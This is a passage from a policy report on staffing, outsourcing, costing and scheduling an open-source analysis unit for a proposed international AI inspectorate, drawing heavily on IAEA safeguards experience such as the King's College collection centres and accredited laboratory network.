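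The agreement should also forbid governments from punishing staff or their families for the inspectorate's work. This would go further than Article 100, which protects officials from improper influence but does not mention relatives. The ban would be hard to enforce, and a frightened analyst might not report a threat, so the unit has to assume that any of its analysts could be under pressure.

### Who should hold a country file

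Two Chinese nationals would probably understand Chinese records best, but Washington would say that China was inspecting itself. Two Americans might read Chinese very well, especially if they had worked in government, but Beijing would object to that government background. Two people from other countries would look more neutral but would probably miss more.

Pairing a Chinese analyst with one from another country is worth some extra suspicion from Washington, because together they can notice more than two outsiders would. Suppose the Chinese analyst notices 70 per cent of the important details in a set of documents and an outsider notices 50 per cent. If they miss things independently, the mixed pair will notice 85 per cent, while two outsiders would notice 75 per cent. These figures are invented, and real analysts share some blind spots, so the actual totals would be lower.

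The core team below follows this reasoning for the two most important files. The nationalities are only examples.

| Job | China file | United States file |
|---|---|---|
| Lead country analyst | Singaporean | Brazilian |
| Second country analyst | Chinese | American |
| Text collector | Mexican | Vietnamese |
| Language and records specialist | Malaysian | Irish |
| Editor-reviewer | Kenyan | Swiss |
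| Imagery analyst | Argentine, shared | Argentine, shared |
| Chip and data-centre engineer | Indian, shared | Indian, shared |
| Trade analyst | South African, shared | South African, shared |
| Data engineers | Finnish and Indonesian, shared | Finnish and Indonesian, shared |

Hiring staff of different nationalities is not enough if one person can still drop a lead or delete evidence alone. Both analysts in a pair should have to agree before closing a lead, but either should be able to keep it open and send it to the editor-reviewer, even if this creates some unnecessary work. Both data engineers should have to approve any deletion from the archive.

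The unit should also avoid assigning a file only to people from one political camp, even if their nationalities differ. Beijing might see little difference between a Briton and an American, and Washington could see little between a Chinese analyst and one from a close partner of China. A limit of one fifth of the unit's posts for any nationality would be reasonable once the unit is large enough for that fraction to be meaningful.

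Scarce skills limit how geographically balanced the staff can be. Blix expected that weapons specialists from Africa would be hard to find, and few countries have many engineers who have designed advanced AI chips. But UNMOVIC found that people from countries without weapons programmes brought other skills and viewpoints that could temper their colleagues' judgements. An AI unit could fill its editing, trade and imagery jobs from a much wider range of countries than its engineering job.

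The lead analyst on the China file may be the hardest person to find. UNMOVIC had continual trouble recruiting linguists who understood both the technology and local Iraqi jargon. The unit should start this search before it fills the easier posts. Until it finds someone, a Chinese and an American analyst could run the file together, with the editor-reviewer settling their disagreements.

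## What should the unit do itself, and what should it contract out?

Contracting could solve part of the hiring problem. A university that already employs ten Chinese-speaking researchers could start collecting documents within weeks, while the inspectorate might spend a year looking for its lead analyst on China. But a contractor has other clients and learns from each request what the inspectorate wants to know, so some jobs may not be safe to send outside.

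### Four arrangements

The inspectorate could employ everyone who works on open sources, or it could employ a core of analysts and pay outside teams to collect material for them. It could give whole questions to a network of outside teams that it has tested and accredited, and compare their answers. Or it could contract out everything and keep only a manager to run the contracts.

| | All in house | In-house core, outside collectors | Accredited network | Everything contracted |
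|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Best | Good, if collectors cover whole regions | Weaker, because several teams see each question | Worst |
| Continuity | Good, apart from staff rotation | Good, if the core keeps the archive | Fair, because the others can carry on if one team leaves | Poor when a contract ends |
| Language reach | Limited by the number of posts | Wide | Wide | Wide, where suppliers can make money |
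| Surge capacity | Poor | Fair | Good | Good, at a price |
| Control of quality | Direct, but colleagues share blind spots | Good, if the core checks original documents | Good, because the inspectorate can compare teams | Poor, because nobody is left to judge the work |
| Donor influence | Low, if the regular budget pays | Moderate | Moderate, if there are many donors | High, if donors pay the suppliers |
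| Cost | High for skills the unit seldom needs | Moderate | High, because teams repeat one another's work | Low at first, then hard to predict |

Contracting everything out would be the quickest way to start, but the inspectorate would soon have no staff who could judge the quality of the files it received. It would also have to either show confidential declarations to its suppliers or give up comparing them with public records.

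Hiring staff for languages and skills that the unit needs only occasionally is wasteful. Suppose the public records of one small state take 250 hours a year to read, and a contractor charges $100 an hour (both figures are invented). The contractor would cost $25,000 a year, while a P3 analyst hired for that state alone would cost at least $109,000, or $436 for each hour of reading. The analyst would be cheaper only if the work took more than about 1,090 hours a year. In practice the analyst would cover several states, but probably wouldn't know all of their languages and planning rules.

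An in-house team that has worked together for years also tends to use the same search terms and trust the same newspapers, so an outside team may find documents it has overlooked.

### How the IAEA divides the work

The IAEA keeps a core team in-house and also uses outside collectors. According to its plan for 2012–2013, the regular budget paid for most routine collection and analysis of open sources. The agency asked support programmes for help with particular needs, such as new tools, regional sources and experienced consultants. It relied on them more heavily to improve its satellite work, and the plan lists no development activities for that work under the regular budget.

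Britain pays for the best-documented outside collectors. Tushingham (2011), in *UK Safeguards Support Programme*, names King's College London as the contractor for two regional collection centres, which it opened in November 2001 and July 2003. The British report does not name the regions, but the IAEA's plan lists them as the Middle East and East Asia.

Each month, both centres sent the IAEA abstracts of nuclear-related material from English and regional-language sources. In the year to March 2011, they also updated five country profiles, wrote a new one and sent twelve political briefings. The Middle East centre updated a report on scientific conferences and prepared another on civilian nuclear infrastructure.

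This would suit an AI inspectorate quite well. A centre for South-East Asia, for example, could send monthly abstracts of data-centre approvals and power contracts, with the original text attached, and keep a profile of each country's chip importers, electricity supply and planning procedures. The unit could order an ad hoc report when it needed something unusual, such as a list of firms that install liquid cooling.

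The IAEA and King's changed the division of labour as they gained experience. King's began by sending ordinary text, then tagged the people, companies, institutions and places so that software could build indexes and distinguish similar names. At first IAEA staff consulted the tagged files on a King's server. By March 2010 King's had transferred all of them to the agency, which planned to do the tagging itself so that King's could concentrate on finding material. An AI inspectorate should hold the files itself from the beginning, because a contractor that runs the database may be able to see what the inspectorate's staff look up.

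King's also took on trade research. It was already talking to companies and trade associations through a British government project on the purchasing of nuclear-related goods. That project led to a series of reports, each covering the world's manufacturers of one sensitive technology, the export controls on it, and who might start making it next. Holmes and Tushingham (2017), in *UK Safeguards Support Programme*, count 14 of these reports in the year to March 2015 and eight in the following year. An AI unit could order similar reports on high-bandwidth memory, large transformers or cooling equipment. Writing them takes a lot of specialist knowledge, and ordering them reveals little about which state the unit suspects.

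In the IAEA's plan, outside collection came from Britain and from support programmes in Belgium, France, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, which supplied national and regional information. China took part in other safeguards work but had no open-source task in the plan. An AI inspectorate could hardly leave its collection on East Asia to a London team funded by the British government, because Beijing would see the team as aligned with the West.

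### What the regional centres cost and achieved

Britain does not appear to have published a separate cost for the centres. Its whole support programme contributed £5 million from 2021 to 2024, or roughly £1.7 million a year. That money also paid for laboratory work, training and experts in Vienna, so Britain probably spent well under £1.7 million a year on the two centres. Stotles' *Nuclear Safeguards Programme*, a contract notice, lists £19.5 million, but this covers technical support for both the IAEA and the British energy ministry, so it is not a suitable estimate for a collection centre.

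No independent evaluation of the centres seems to be public either. Tushingham wrote in 2011 that the IAEA would have less confidence in its conclusions without the information the centres supplied. UKNNL used almost the same sentence in its report for 2021–2024. This is the sponsor's standard description of the centres, and it includes no example of a site, purchase or false declaration that they helped to find.

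The IAEA's own choices are somewhat better evidence. In October 2015, Britain offered the agency money for either satellite images and equipment or collection by King's, and the agency asked to spend it on keeping King's. Holmes and Tushingham add that a separate contract between King's and the IAEA helped pay for some East Asian work that year. The centres were still running in March 2024, more than 22 years after the first one opened, although UKNNL's later reports do not name the contractor. The agency evidently found the work useful, but it might not have paid the full price from its own budget.

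Even the record of what the centres produced is imperfect. The summary of the British report for 2015–2016 counts seven updated country profiles and three ad hoc reports, but its detailed entries describe eight profiles and two ad hoc reports. Some of the difference may come from how the writers classified one document. An AI inspectorate should keep its own count of what it receives and record which items its analysts used.

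The work is sensitive even though the sources are public. A tender listed on Stotles, a government contracts website, covers monthly abstracts and reports on nuclear technology in certain regions, which closely matches the centres' work. The supplier must provide linguists who can offer "nuanced cultural insight" and must pass rigorous vetting before work starts. Anyone who saw the full set of abstracts could learn a good deal about what the IAEA watches.

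### A network of laboratories as a model

The IAEA already has a system for using outside experts whom it does not fully trust. It tests some of its inspectors' swipe samples for uranium and plutonium particles at its own laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, and sends others to accredited laboratories in member states.

A new laboratory qualifies by measuring test samples. In 2011, a Brazilian laboratory had just passed, a South Korean one was measuring its samples, and two in China were starting the process. After laboratories qualify, the IAEA and its partners continue to test them by making swipes with particles of known composition and checking whether the laboratories find the particles and measure them correctly. The laboratories also compare results and have met every year since the 1990s to discuss errors and methods. IAEA staff evaluate the laboratories' measurements alongside everything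 else they know about the state.

The agency can use laboratories that some members would otherwise distrust, because other laboratories can check their results. One of these laboratories belongs to AWE, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, and others are in Moscow and St Petersburg. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical weapons and industry, also relies on outside laboratories that must keep passing its tests.

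Accreditation can take years. A British laboratory in Preston began analysing samples for the IAEA in February 2014, but according to UKNNL the agency did not complete the final accreditation assessment until 2019. The IAEA also said in its plan for 2012–2013 that the network was working at full capacity, with substantial delays in some kinds of analysis.

A laboratory that does good work can also stop offering it. In the year to March 2011, the British defence company QinetiQ analysed 27 of the 37 swipes that Britain handled for the IAEA, including 15 urgent ones. In November 2010 it announced that it was closing its laboratory, for what Holmes and Tushingham call "commercial reasons". The British programme then worked to move QinetiQ's technique to AWE. The IAEA received its own, more advanced instrument in May 2011 and hired a British expert for three months to help develop its use. AWE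 later installed a similar instrument, but needed almost a year to set it up, prove that it worked and finish the first batch of samples.

### Why texts are harder to test

Samples suit this system because a laboratory can measure the uranium in a particle without knowing which country it came from, so the IAEA can remove the country's name. If two competent laboratories disagree, at least one has probably made a mistake or contaminated the sample.

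Removing the company and town from a planning notice would take away most of its value, because an outside team could not look up the owner, find the substation or order older satellite images. If the unit left the names in, the team would know which country it was judging, and might recognise the case or find the answer online. For a real suspected site, there may be no known answer until inspectors visit. Agreement between two teams is also weaker evidence than agreement between two laboratories, because both teams may have read the same false report.

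The unit can still run some useful tests. It could choose a data centre that opened recently, give several teams only documents from before the public announcement, and ask them what the building was and how much power it would use. The data centre would need to be recent because an AI model might have learned the answer for an older one in training. The unit could also put a few invented tenders into a closed collection and see which teams found them and which noticed that they were false. It should never put them on the open web, where other people might believe them.

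Parallel searches can give a rough idea of how much all the searchers have missed. Suppose two teams search separately for documents about one province. One finds 30 relevant documents and the other 24, with 18 in common.

1. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 documents, or 60 per cent.
2. If it also found 60 per cent of all the relevant documents, the total is 24 divided by 0.6, or 40.
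3. Together the teams found 36 different documents, so they probably missed about four.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It works only if the two searches are independent. Teams that use the same search engine tend to find the same easy documents, which makes the estimate too low. The unit should therefore choose teams with different languages, tools and habits, and treat the estimate as a minimum.

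### What only the unit can compare

Suppose an outside team finds 40 data centres in one state, and the state has declared 37 of them. The team can't tell which three are missing from the declaration, because that requires access to both lists. Barletta and colleagues call the IAEA's position "unique" because the agency can compare public information with what states have declared and what inspectors have found.

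Showing declarations to even a trusted contractor would be risky, because the courts and security services of the country where it works could compel it to hand over its files. After a single leak, governments might declare as little as possible. The inspectorate could have contractors work inside its own building under its own secrecy rules, but they would then be staff in practice while still answering to another employer.

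Requests to contractors can also reveal which sites the unit suspects. Standing orders avoid this, because a contractor that sends every new data-centre approval in a region each month doesn't learn which ones interest the unit. One-off requests are riskier, so the unit could ask about twelve sites when it is interested in only three. Paying for the nine extra answers is reasonable for an important lead but too expensive for routine work.

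States could reduce the problem by publishing part of their declarations, such as the addresses of their commercial data centres, so that anyone could look for large sites that were missing. Governments would probably refuse to publish the locations of military clusters or the number of chips at each address, so the unit would still have to make the harder comparisons.

### What outsiders can do better

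Unlike the unit, outsiders can publish their evidence, disagree with the inspectorate in public, and start work before any treaty exists. Independent researchers, for example, discredited the claim that China had 3,000 nuclear warheads.

A project on North Korea is a good example of work done without access. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Completes Multi-year VERTIC-led Project on Open-Source Assessments* (2026), the project began in 2019, and its main findings were presented in Vienna on 26 March 2026. Canada's foreign ministry paid for the project, and VERTIC, a British organisation that studies how to verify treaties, led it. VERTIC's partners were the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in the United States, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, and Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risks.

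VERTIC and CNS first modelled North Korea's production of nuclear material, from uranium mines to material for weapons. Open Nuclear Network then used the results to study what kinds of nuclear force the country could build with that much material. In a second phase, the partners estimated how production might develop from 2024 to 2034.

VERTIC and Open Nuclear Network combined several kinds of evidence. They revised their estimates of uranium enrichment partly from photographs that North Korean state media showed in 2024 and 2025. With Uppsala University in Sweden, they modelled the core of a new reactor at Yongbyon and worked out plausible ways of running it and how each might look in satellite images. For a study of explosives tests, Open Nuclear Network examined test sites in five nuclear-armed states before comparing them with sites in North Korea. It also published a general guide to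 such tests that other researchers could use.

Independent groups could begin comparable work on AI now. They could model how many advanced chips each country can make, import and power, then publish the range of possible totals. They could also write guides to what data centres look like in different climates, and maintain the kind of public database that Krawec proposes. By the time an inspectorate opened, its analysts would have methods that critics had already tried to find flaws in. The North Korea project sought such criticism at a workshop in Seoul in November 2025, where outside experts discussed its assessments.

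Open Nuclear Network's account, though, lists the group's achievements without saying which estimates turned out to be wrong. Nobody can determine that without inspections in North Korea. One government also paid for the project, although the researchers were free to reach their own conclusions. *Too much information, too little IAEA* (Fischer, 2026), a short essay by a master's student in peace studies, sensibly argues that such groups can help fill gaps in the IAEA's monitoring, but that open-source work is most effective when combined with inspections.

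Private foundations can also pay for outside work, usually for a limited time. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Ridgeway Information Ltd* records two grants to a company that developed ways to analyse public images, video and other media to help the IAEA. The first began in 2018 and lasted 30 months. The second, which Carnegie described as final, was made in 2020 for 36 months. Carnegie has also supported King's College London, whose researchers built software that searches public data and passes possible leads to a human analyst, according to the college's *Nuclear Safeguards*. Such grants suit building a tool or testing a method, but they are a poor way to pay for monthly collection, which the unit will need for as long as the agreement lasts.

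Publication can also alert a suspected state, and the inspectorate can't stop a group it doesn't pay from publishing. Someone who wants to mislead the inspectorate might plant a document with a respected independent research group so that the unit receives it from a source it trusts. The unit should therefore check the original documents behind outsiders' work as carefully as those it collects itself.

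### Who should do what

An AI inspectorate should keep a core team in-house, use outside collectors, and turn to a small accredited network for the most important questions. Even with only three people, the unit would have to compare records with declarations, decide which leads to pursue and write the findings itself.

| Task | What the unit does | What outside teams do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public records with declarations | All of it | Nothing |
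| Leads and findings | Chooses leads, keeps the search log and signs findings | Comment on evidence that is already public |
| Collection on the United States and China | Its own analysts do the main work | Two teams for each country search in parallel and report what they find |
| Collection on other states | Reads abstracts and opens the important originals | Regional centres collect, summarise and update country profiles |
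| Translation | Checks every passage that a finding relies on | Translate languages that the unit seldom needs |
| Satellite images | Chooses sites and identifies equipment | Supply corrected images and change alerts, and interpret radar at first |
| Chip supply | Compares public figures with confidential sales records | Report on who makes, sells and installs each important part |
| Software | Runs the archive and tests every tool | Develop tools, but have no access to the search log |
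| Methods and public databases | Imports the data and tests the methods | Publish, maintain and criticise them |
| Emergencies | Decides what is urgent | Provide extra readers at short notice |

The United States and China need different treatment from other states because their records will keep full-time analysts busy and because each government will look for signs that the other has influenced the collectors. A regional centre and a part-time analyst should be enough for a state with a few hundred AI chips.

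Cost-free experts fall between staff and contractors. UKNNL reports that Britain lent the IAEA a satellite image analyst on this basis in January 2020 for two years, then extended the post to January 2025. Over five years, an agency can start to treat a loan as a permanent job, so an AI unit that borrows a specialist should decide on the day the specialist arrives who will take over the work.

### Terms for the contracts

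Every outside team should disclose who pays it. The unit could require a public list of all funders that provided more than 5 per cent of the team's income in the past three years, and of any money at all from AI developers, chip makers, data-centre companies or intelligence services. A team that works mainly for the American government should not collect information on China, though it might still write a good report on chip factories in Europe.

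Donors will sometimes want to pay for collection directly, as Britain does. The inspectorate should accept money for a general purpose, such as coverage of the Middle East, and then choose the contractor and the questions itself. Britain's 2015 offer let the IAEA choose between images and King's, but Britain had set the options. A common fund with several donors would give the unit more freedom and make it easier to refuse a donor who wanted a particular result.

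A contractor should give the unit its sources as well as its summaries, because a summary might report that a company "has 8,000 chips" when the original describes only a plan to buy them. Each source should come as a saved copy in the original language, with the date, the web address and the search terms that led to it. The contractor should also include a sample of what it rejected, so that the unit can test the contractor's judgement. The inspectorate should own all of this material and receive it in a common file format, so that a new contractor could continue the work.

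Contractors must follow the same collection rules as the unit, including the limits on paying collectors in mainland China. The contract should require them to report how they obtained each document, and it should allow the unit to check a few of the documents without warning.

Academics will want to publish, and the unit should let them use any public material they find, perhaps after a six-month delay. A ban would drive away good researchers and remove the main benefit of having outsiders. Academics should not publish the unit's questions, though, because those could reveal its suspicions even after the work had ended.

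For the most important questions, the unit should hire two teams in different countries and keep each from seeing the other's work. For example, teams in Singapore and Brazil could both search for a Chinese company's data centres, and the unit could compare their findings. This doubles the cost, so it should be routine only for the United States and China, with occasional checks elsewhere. The unit could also ask a public body, such as the European Union's Satellite Centre in Spain, for a second reading of a satellite image. The centre analyses images for the EU and its members, so the inspectorate would need a different reader for a site in Europe.

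Finally, the unit should be able to keep monitoring every country if it loses any supplier. For each contractor, at least one member of the unit's staff should be able to do the same work, even if much more slowly. Contracts should require a year's notice and several weeks of help for whoever takes over, and should let the inspectorate hire the contractor's staff if the contractor closes. Once a year, the unit could stop using one contractor's material for a month to see how much its own analysts still find.

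## How large should the unit be, what would it cost and how fast could it be built?

The size of the core team depends mostly on how much work each analyst can finish in a year. The best public estimate is more than 25 years old and covers only satellite images. It comes from Christer Andersson's *IAEA Safeguards* (2000), a study by the Swedish company SSC Satellitbild, funded by Sweden's support programme. The study contains a plan for the imagery team that the IAEA opened the following year.

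### The Swedish plan

Andersson costed three versions of the team. The dollar figures are yearly costs at the prices of the time.

| | Reduced | Phase 1 | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tasks a year | about 80 | about 145 | about 190 |
| Images a year | 121 | 244 | 297 |
| Staff costs | $310,000 | $430,000 | $550,000 |
| Images | $444,000 | $902,000 | $1,030,000 |
| Equipment and upkeep | $33,000 | $50,000 | $61,000 |
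| Training | $54,000 | $55,000 | $59,000 |
| Total | $841,000 | $1,437,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Share of the 1996 safeguards budget | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

In a year, the Phase 1 team would update about 45 files on particular safeguards issues, prepare maps and background for 60 areas, and check 40 areas for changes or undeclared activities. Each file or area counted as one task, which would need one or two images and slightly more than a week of one person's time.

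Images were the largest cost in every version, at 53 to 63 per cent of the total. But Andersson concluded that staff numbers would limit the team's output, because extra images are useless if nobody has time to examine them. Each person in the Reduced team would complete about 0.7 tasks a week, compared with 0.9 in the other two teams, because its three people would have to share the management and other overheads. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks gives about $10,500 a task for the Reduced team and $8,900 for the Enlarged one.

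Andersson thought a team with fewer than three professionals could not give inspectors regular support. Such a team could serve as a "seed unit" for a larger one later, or the IAEA could pay an existing image-analysis organisation to do all the work.

These numbers are estimates made before the team existed. They also leave out office space, general technical support, two cost-free experts for the early years, and training that governments were expected to provide free. The company may have hoped to do some of the work, since its plan for the pilot studies includes business trips between Stockholm and Vienna. But IAEA staff reviewed the inputs twice, and the company had practical experience processing images.

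### What the IAEA spends now

Two lines in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) come closest to showing what the agency's open-source and imagery work costs. "Unfunded" means the agency wants to do the work but needs voluntary contributions to pay for it.

| Budget line for 2026 | Regular budget | Unfunded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State infrastructure analysis | €2.94 million | €1.70 million | €4.63 million |
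| Information collection and analysis | €4.52 million | €1.56 million | €6.08 million |
| Both lines | €7.46 million | €3.26 million | €10.72 million |
| All nuclear verification | €171.4 million | €40.2 million | €211.6 million |

The first line funds the section whose head explained the agency's satellite work to Quevenco in 2016. It makes up 1.7 per cent of the regular verification budget, almost the same share as in the Phase 1 plan. The match is partly coincidental, because the line also covers specialist reports on the nuclear fuel cycle, and the budget does not separate their cost from the section's.

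The number of images has grown much faster than funding. The IAEA acquired 1,768 images in 2023, seven times as many as the Phase 1 team would have bought. Even the largest expansion in the Swedish study, to three Enlarged teams with 15 people, would have used only about 900 a year. At Phase 1 prices, 1,768 images would cost $6.5 million, which is more than the whole State infrastructure line (about $5.3 million including the unfunded part, at $1.15 to the euro). Either images have become much cheaper or other budgets and donors pay for many of them, and probably both.

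The number of images may also be a less reliable guide to costs than it used to be. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency now streams satellite images online and picks the most relevant ones directly from a supplier's catalogue. Andersson had recommended paying suppliers about 30 per cent more to choose and prepare the images.

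Several costs cannot be separated out. The second budget line covers open sources, commercial databases and unspecified "other sources". Neither line shows how much goes on salaries, images or subscriptions, and trade analysis has no line of its own. Computing, security and shared services such as administration appear elsewhere as totals for the whole department.

The budget does at least limit the number of staff. If an analyst costs the agency about €150,000 a year, the regular money in both lines would pay for at most 50 people, and fewer once the agency had bought any images or data. For comparison, the IAEA budgets €10.5 million for safeguards in Iran alone.

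### From states to staff

The following calculation applies the Swedish method to an AI unit, using the number of tasks each state creates, the number an analyst completes, and the number of other staff the analysts need.

A task could be updating the file on one data centre, following up one lead, or comparing one state's latest register of chips with public records. Suppose the small unit does 100 tasks a year on each of the United States and China: 60 site files, 36 leads and four quarterly registers. The medium unit does 150 on each country and the large unit does 250, because they also examine smaller sites and weaker leads. Every other state with large AI data centres needs 20 tasks a year, and a state with few AI chips needs two, including its yearly review.

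The study assumes about 40 working weeks a year for its rates of 0.7 to 0.9 tasks a week. A middle value of 0.8 gives 32 tasks a year for each analyst.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| States covered | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Tasks on the United States and China | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks on other states with large data centres | 60 (3 states) | 200 (10 states) | 400 (20 states) |
| Tasks on the remaining states | 10 (5 states) | 56 (28 states) | 156 (78 states) |
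| Total tasks | 270 | 556 | 1,056 |
| Analysts, at 32 tasks each | 9 | 18 | 33 |
| Language specialists | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Editor-reviewers | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Data engineers | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Head and deputy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total staff | 16 | 30 | 55 |

"Analysts" here includes text collectors, imagery and trade analysts, and the chip engineer. The small unit is therefore the size of the fifteen-person team for the Chinese and American files, plus a head. It has only one imagery analyst, one trade analyst and one chip engineer, so one resignation could stop imagery, trade or chip work for months.

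The number of tasks is the weakest part of this calculation, since nobody has run such a unit. If the United States and China each needed 300 tasks a year instead of 150, the medium unit would need 27 analysts rather than 18. Even the IAEA, after decades of experience, wants outside help to better forecast its safeguards workload.

### What the three units would cost

The figures below are yearly costs in thousands of dollars.

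| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,800 | 5,250 | 9,625 |
| Satellite images | 632 | 1,390 | 2,690 |
| Chinese databases | 150 | 300 | 400 |
| Trade, company and patent data | 250 | 500 | 800 |
| AI models and the computers to run them | 400 | 800 | 1,400 |
| General computing, security and shared services | 688 | 1,290 | 2,365 |
| Outside collection teams | 500 | 1,900 | 2,800 |
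| Training and travel | 160 | 300 | 550 |
| Total | 5,580 | 11,730 | 20,630 |

**Staff.** The small team would earn an average of about $120,000 each at the starting pay in the IAEA's job notices. Adding an assumed 45 per cent for pensions, health insurance, relocation and family allowances brings this to roughly $175,000 a post. For a rough comparison, the IAEA safeguards department spent about €224,000 per employee in 2023, including its inspections and equipment.

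**Images.** The Phase 1 plan used about 1.7 images per task and the Reduced plan about 1.5. At 1.6 images per task, the three units would need 432, 890 and 1,690 images a year. We assume an average price of $1,000 per image. The rest of the imagery budget, $200,000 to $1 million, is for regular coverage of wide areas. If single images cost $2,500 each, the medium unit would need another $1.3 million a year.

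**Data and AI.** The prices for databases, AI models and the computers to run them are assumptions too, and suppliers may charge an international inspectorate more or less. The budget line for Chinese databases is small partly because many of them are closed to foreigners, and more money would not reopen them.

**General computing, security and shared services.** The IAEA budgets €18.2 million for safeguards computing and security in 2026, and another €13.5 million for the safeguards department's shared services. Together, these come to about $43,000 for each of the 848 staff the department had in 2023. A new inspectorate would probably pay more at first, because it would have to build its disconnected network before anyone could use it. The table leaves out that one-off cost and the cost of a secure building.

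**Outside teams.** The small unit would pay one team to collect on the United States and another on China, at an assumed $250,000 each. The medium and large units would have two teams for each country. The medium unit would also add three regional centres and the large unit six, at $300,000 each.

Staff now account for nearly half of the total cost and images for about an eighth, roughly the reverse of the Swedish plan. An AI unit needs people to read documents in several languages, and the assumed image price is far lower than in the Swedish plan.

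Without shared computing and services, the medium unit would cost $10.4 million, and the two IAEA budget lines come to about $12.3 million. The IAEA covers many more states, but its member states have much smaller nuclear programmes on average than the few countries that would occupy most of an AI unit's time. The comparison suggests that $10 million to $15 million a year is a reasonable range, though it can't confirm the estimate. At 2025 prices, the medium unit's yearly budget would buy about 380 H100 chips.

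A coalition of ten states could start with the small unit. For a coalition of 40, the medium unit would be better, because it has enough people to cover for one another and can review every member once a year. The case for the large unit is weaker, because much of its extra work would go on small sites, which are hard to find in public sources however many people look.

### If AI tools raise output

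All these staffing figures use a rate from 2000. Today's analysts have faster computers and AI agents that can read, translate and draft, but they also have far more material to check, including forgeries. The IAEA reports that new tools for ranking open-source information have made its analysts more efficient, and that it now has a chatbot that works without an internet connection. The agency doesn't say how much time either has saved.

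The table shows how the medium unit would change if each analyst completed more or fewer tasks. The twelve other staff and all outside contracts stay the same, and each post is budgeted at $228,000, including computing, services, training and travel.

| Tasks per analyst, compared with the Swedish rate | Analysts | Total staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters as many | 24 | 36 | $13.1 million |
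| The same | 18 | 30 | $11.7 million |
| Half as many again | 12 | 24 | $10.4 million |
| Twice as many | 9 | 21 | $9.7 million |
| Three times as many | 6 | 18 | $9.0 million |

Doubling every analyst's output would reduce the budget by only 17 per cent, because the unit would still need images, data, reviewers and a secure network. Tripling it would save even less in practice, because six analysts could not provide pairs for both main countries as well as specialists in images, trade and chips.

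The inspectorate should therefore use any gain in output to examine more sites rather than to dismiss analysts. Eighteen analysts working at twice the Swedish rate could complete 1,152 tasks a year, more than the large unit in the original calculation. They would need more images and probably two or three more editor-reviewers to challenge the additional findings. This assumes the tools are accurate enough for analysts to rely on, which the unit would have to test.

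AI could also increase the workload. If an agent produced 1,000 plausible leads a year and each took an analyst half a day to reject, rejecting them all would take 100 working weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time analysts.

### Who should pay

The IAEA's members fund inspections ahead of information collection and analysis. In 2026, inspections in countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements have no unfunded costs, but voluntary contributions would have to cover 37 per cent of the planned cost of State infrastructure analysis and 26 per cent of the cost of information collection. The share for nuclear verification as a whole is 19 per cent.

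The IAEA plans to spend about €1.5 million from its regular budget in 2026 on inspections in nuclear-armed states with voluntary agreements, and lists another €1.4 million as unfunded. This is a fairly minor task for the IAEA, because these states are allowed to have nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would work mainly in its two most powerful members, so it could not leave half the cost to donors.

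Voluntary contributions can vary a lot from year to year, but an employer that uses them to hire people has to keep paying those people when contributions fall. In 2024 the IAEA received €31.9 million (11.4 per cent) less in voluntary monetary contributions than the year before, while compulsory contributions rose by 2 per cent. Its spending on salaries and benefits rose by €50.5 million in the same year, partly because it had more donor-funded posts. These figures cover the whole agency.

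Suppose donors paid a quarter of the medium unit's budget, about $2.9 million, and one of them provided half of that. If this donor left, the unit would lose nearly $1.5 million a year, which is more than its budget for images, or the full cost of six posts. The head of the unit would probably cut images and outside contracts first, because dismissing staff takes time. Analysts would then have fewer sources while the inspectorate looked for a new donor.

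The regular budget has weaknesses too. IAEA members rejected a proposal to let the budget rise with prices in 2026 and 2027, and froze it at the 2025 level. The IAEA puts the resulting cut at 3.8 per cent a year, or €51 million over the two years. After three years of such cuts, the medium unit would have lost about $1.2 million in purchasing power, enough to pay for five posts. Compulsory contributions can also arrive late, and the agency ran short of cash in 2023.

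On balance, the regular budget should pay for at least the whole small unit: the core analysts, the archive, security, and enough images and data to keep every country file current. That would cost $5.6 million a year. The founding agreement should let this amount rise automatically with prices, since a yearly vote would give any unhappy member a chance to reduce it. The inspectorate should also keep a reserve of six months of the unit's spending, in case a large contributor withholds payment during a dispute.

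Donors could pay for pilots, new tools, some regional centres, extra images and junior posts. The IAEA is seeking voluntary funds for up to 20 technical posts at the two lowest professional grades, and people of more than 100 nationalities have applied. If a donor stopped paying for a junior post in an AI unit, the unit would lose a useful person but not the only one who knew a country file.

Four rules would limit the damage when a donor leaves:

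- No donor should provide more than a fifth of the unit's voluntary money.
- Each donor should promise at least three years of funding and give a year's notice before stopping.
- Before hiring anyone with donated money, the inspectorate should set aside enough to pay that person for a year.
- A donor that gives equipment should also pay for its maintenance and replacement, or the inspectorate should put those costs in its regular budget.

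The last rule reflects a problem the IAEA expects to face soon. Its safeguards department has about 55,600 items of equipment and other assets, which cost more than €259 million. From the late 2020s, the IAEA expects to need more money to replace them than it has received in the past. Servers for AI models would probably wear out or become obsolete faster than cameras and seals.

### A three-year schedule

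The Swedish study proposed 6 to 12 months of pilot projects, then one to two years of trial work, with full operation after three years. Managers would review the results at the end of each phase and correct any problems before continuing. Andersson recommended starting with the easier uses of images, such as preparing for inspections and checking information the agency already had. Searches for undeclared activities could follow once the routines worked.

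He estimated the cost of the pilot phase separately. Its three studies would last a little over six months in total and cost $166,700, including $70,600 for consultants and $69,000 for images. At least three inspectors would take part, with a reduced regular workload. They would use the images in the field and then tell the consultants what had been useful.

An AI unit could follow the same schedule. The staff numbers and costs below lead up to the medium unit.

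| Phase | Staff | Cost | Main work | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, about 9 months | 5 | $0.9 million | Three studies using public sources | The team finds most of a set of known data centres without being told where they are |
| Trial, first year | 16 | $5.6 million | Files on the United States, China and a few other states | Reviewers can trace every finding to its original sources |
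| Trial, second year | 23 | $8.7 million | Yearly reviews of more states, and regular searches for undeclared sites | The unit's probabilities and error rates are good enough for inspectors to use |
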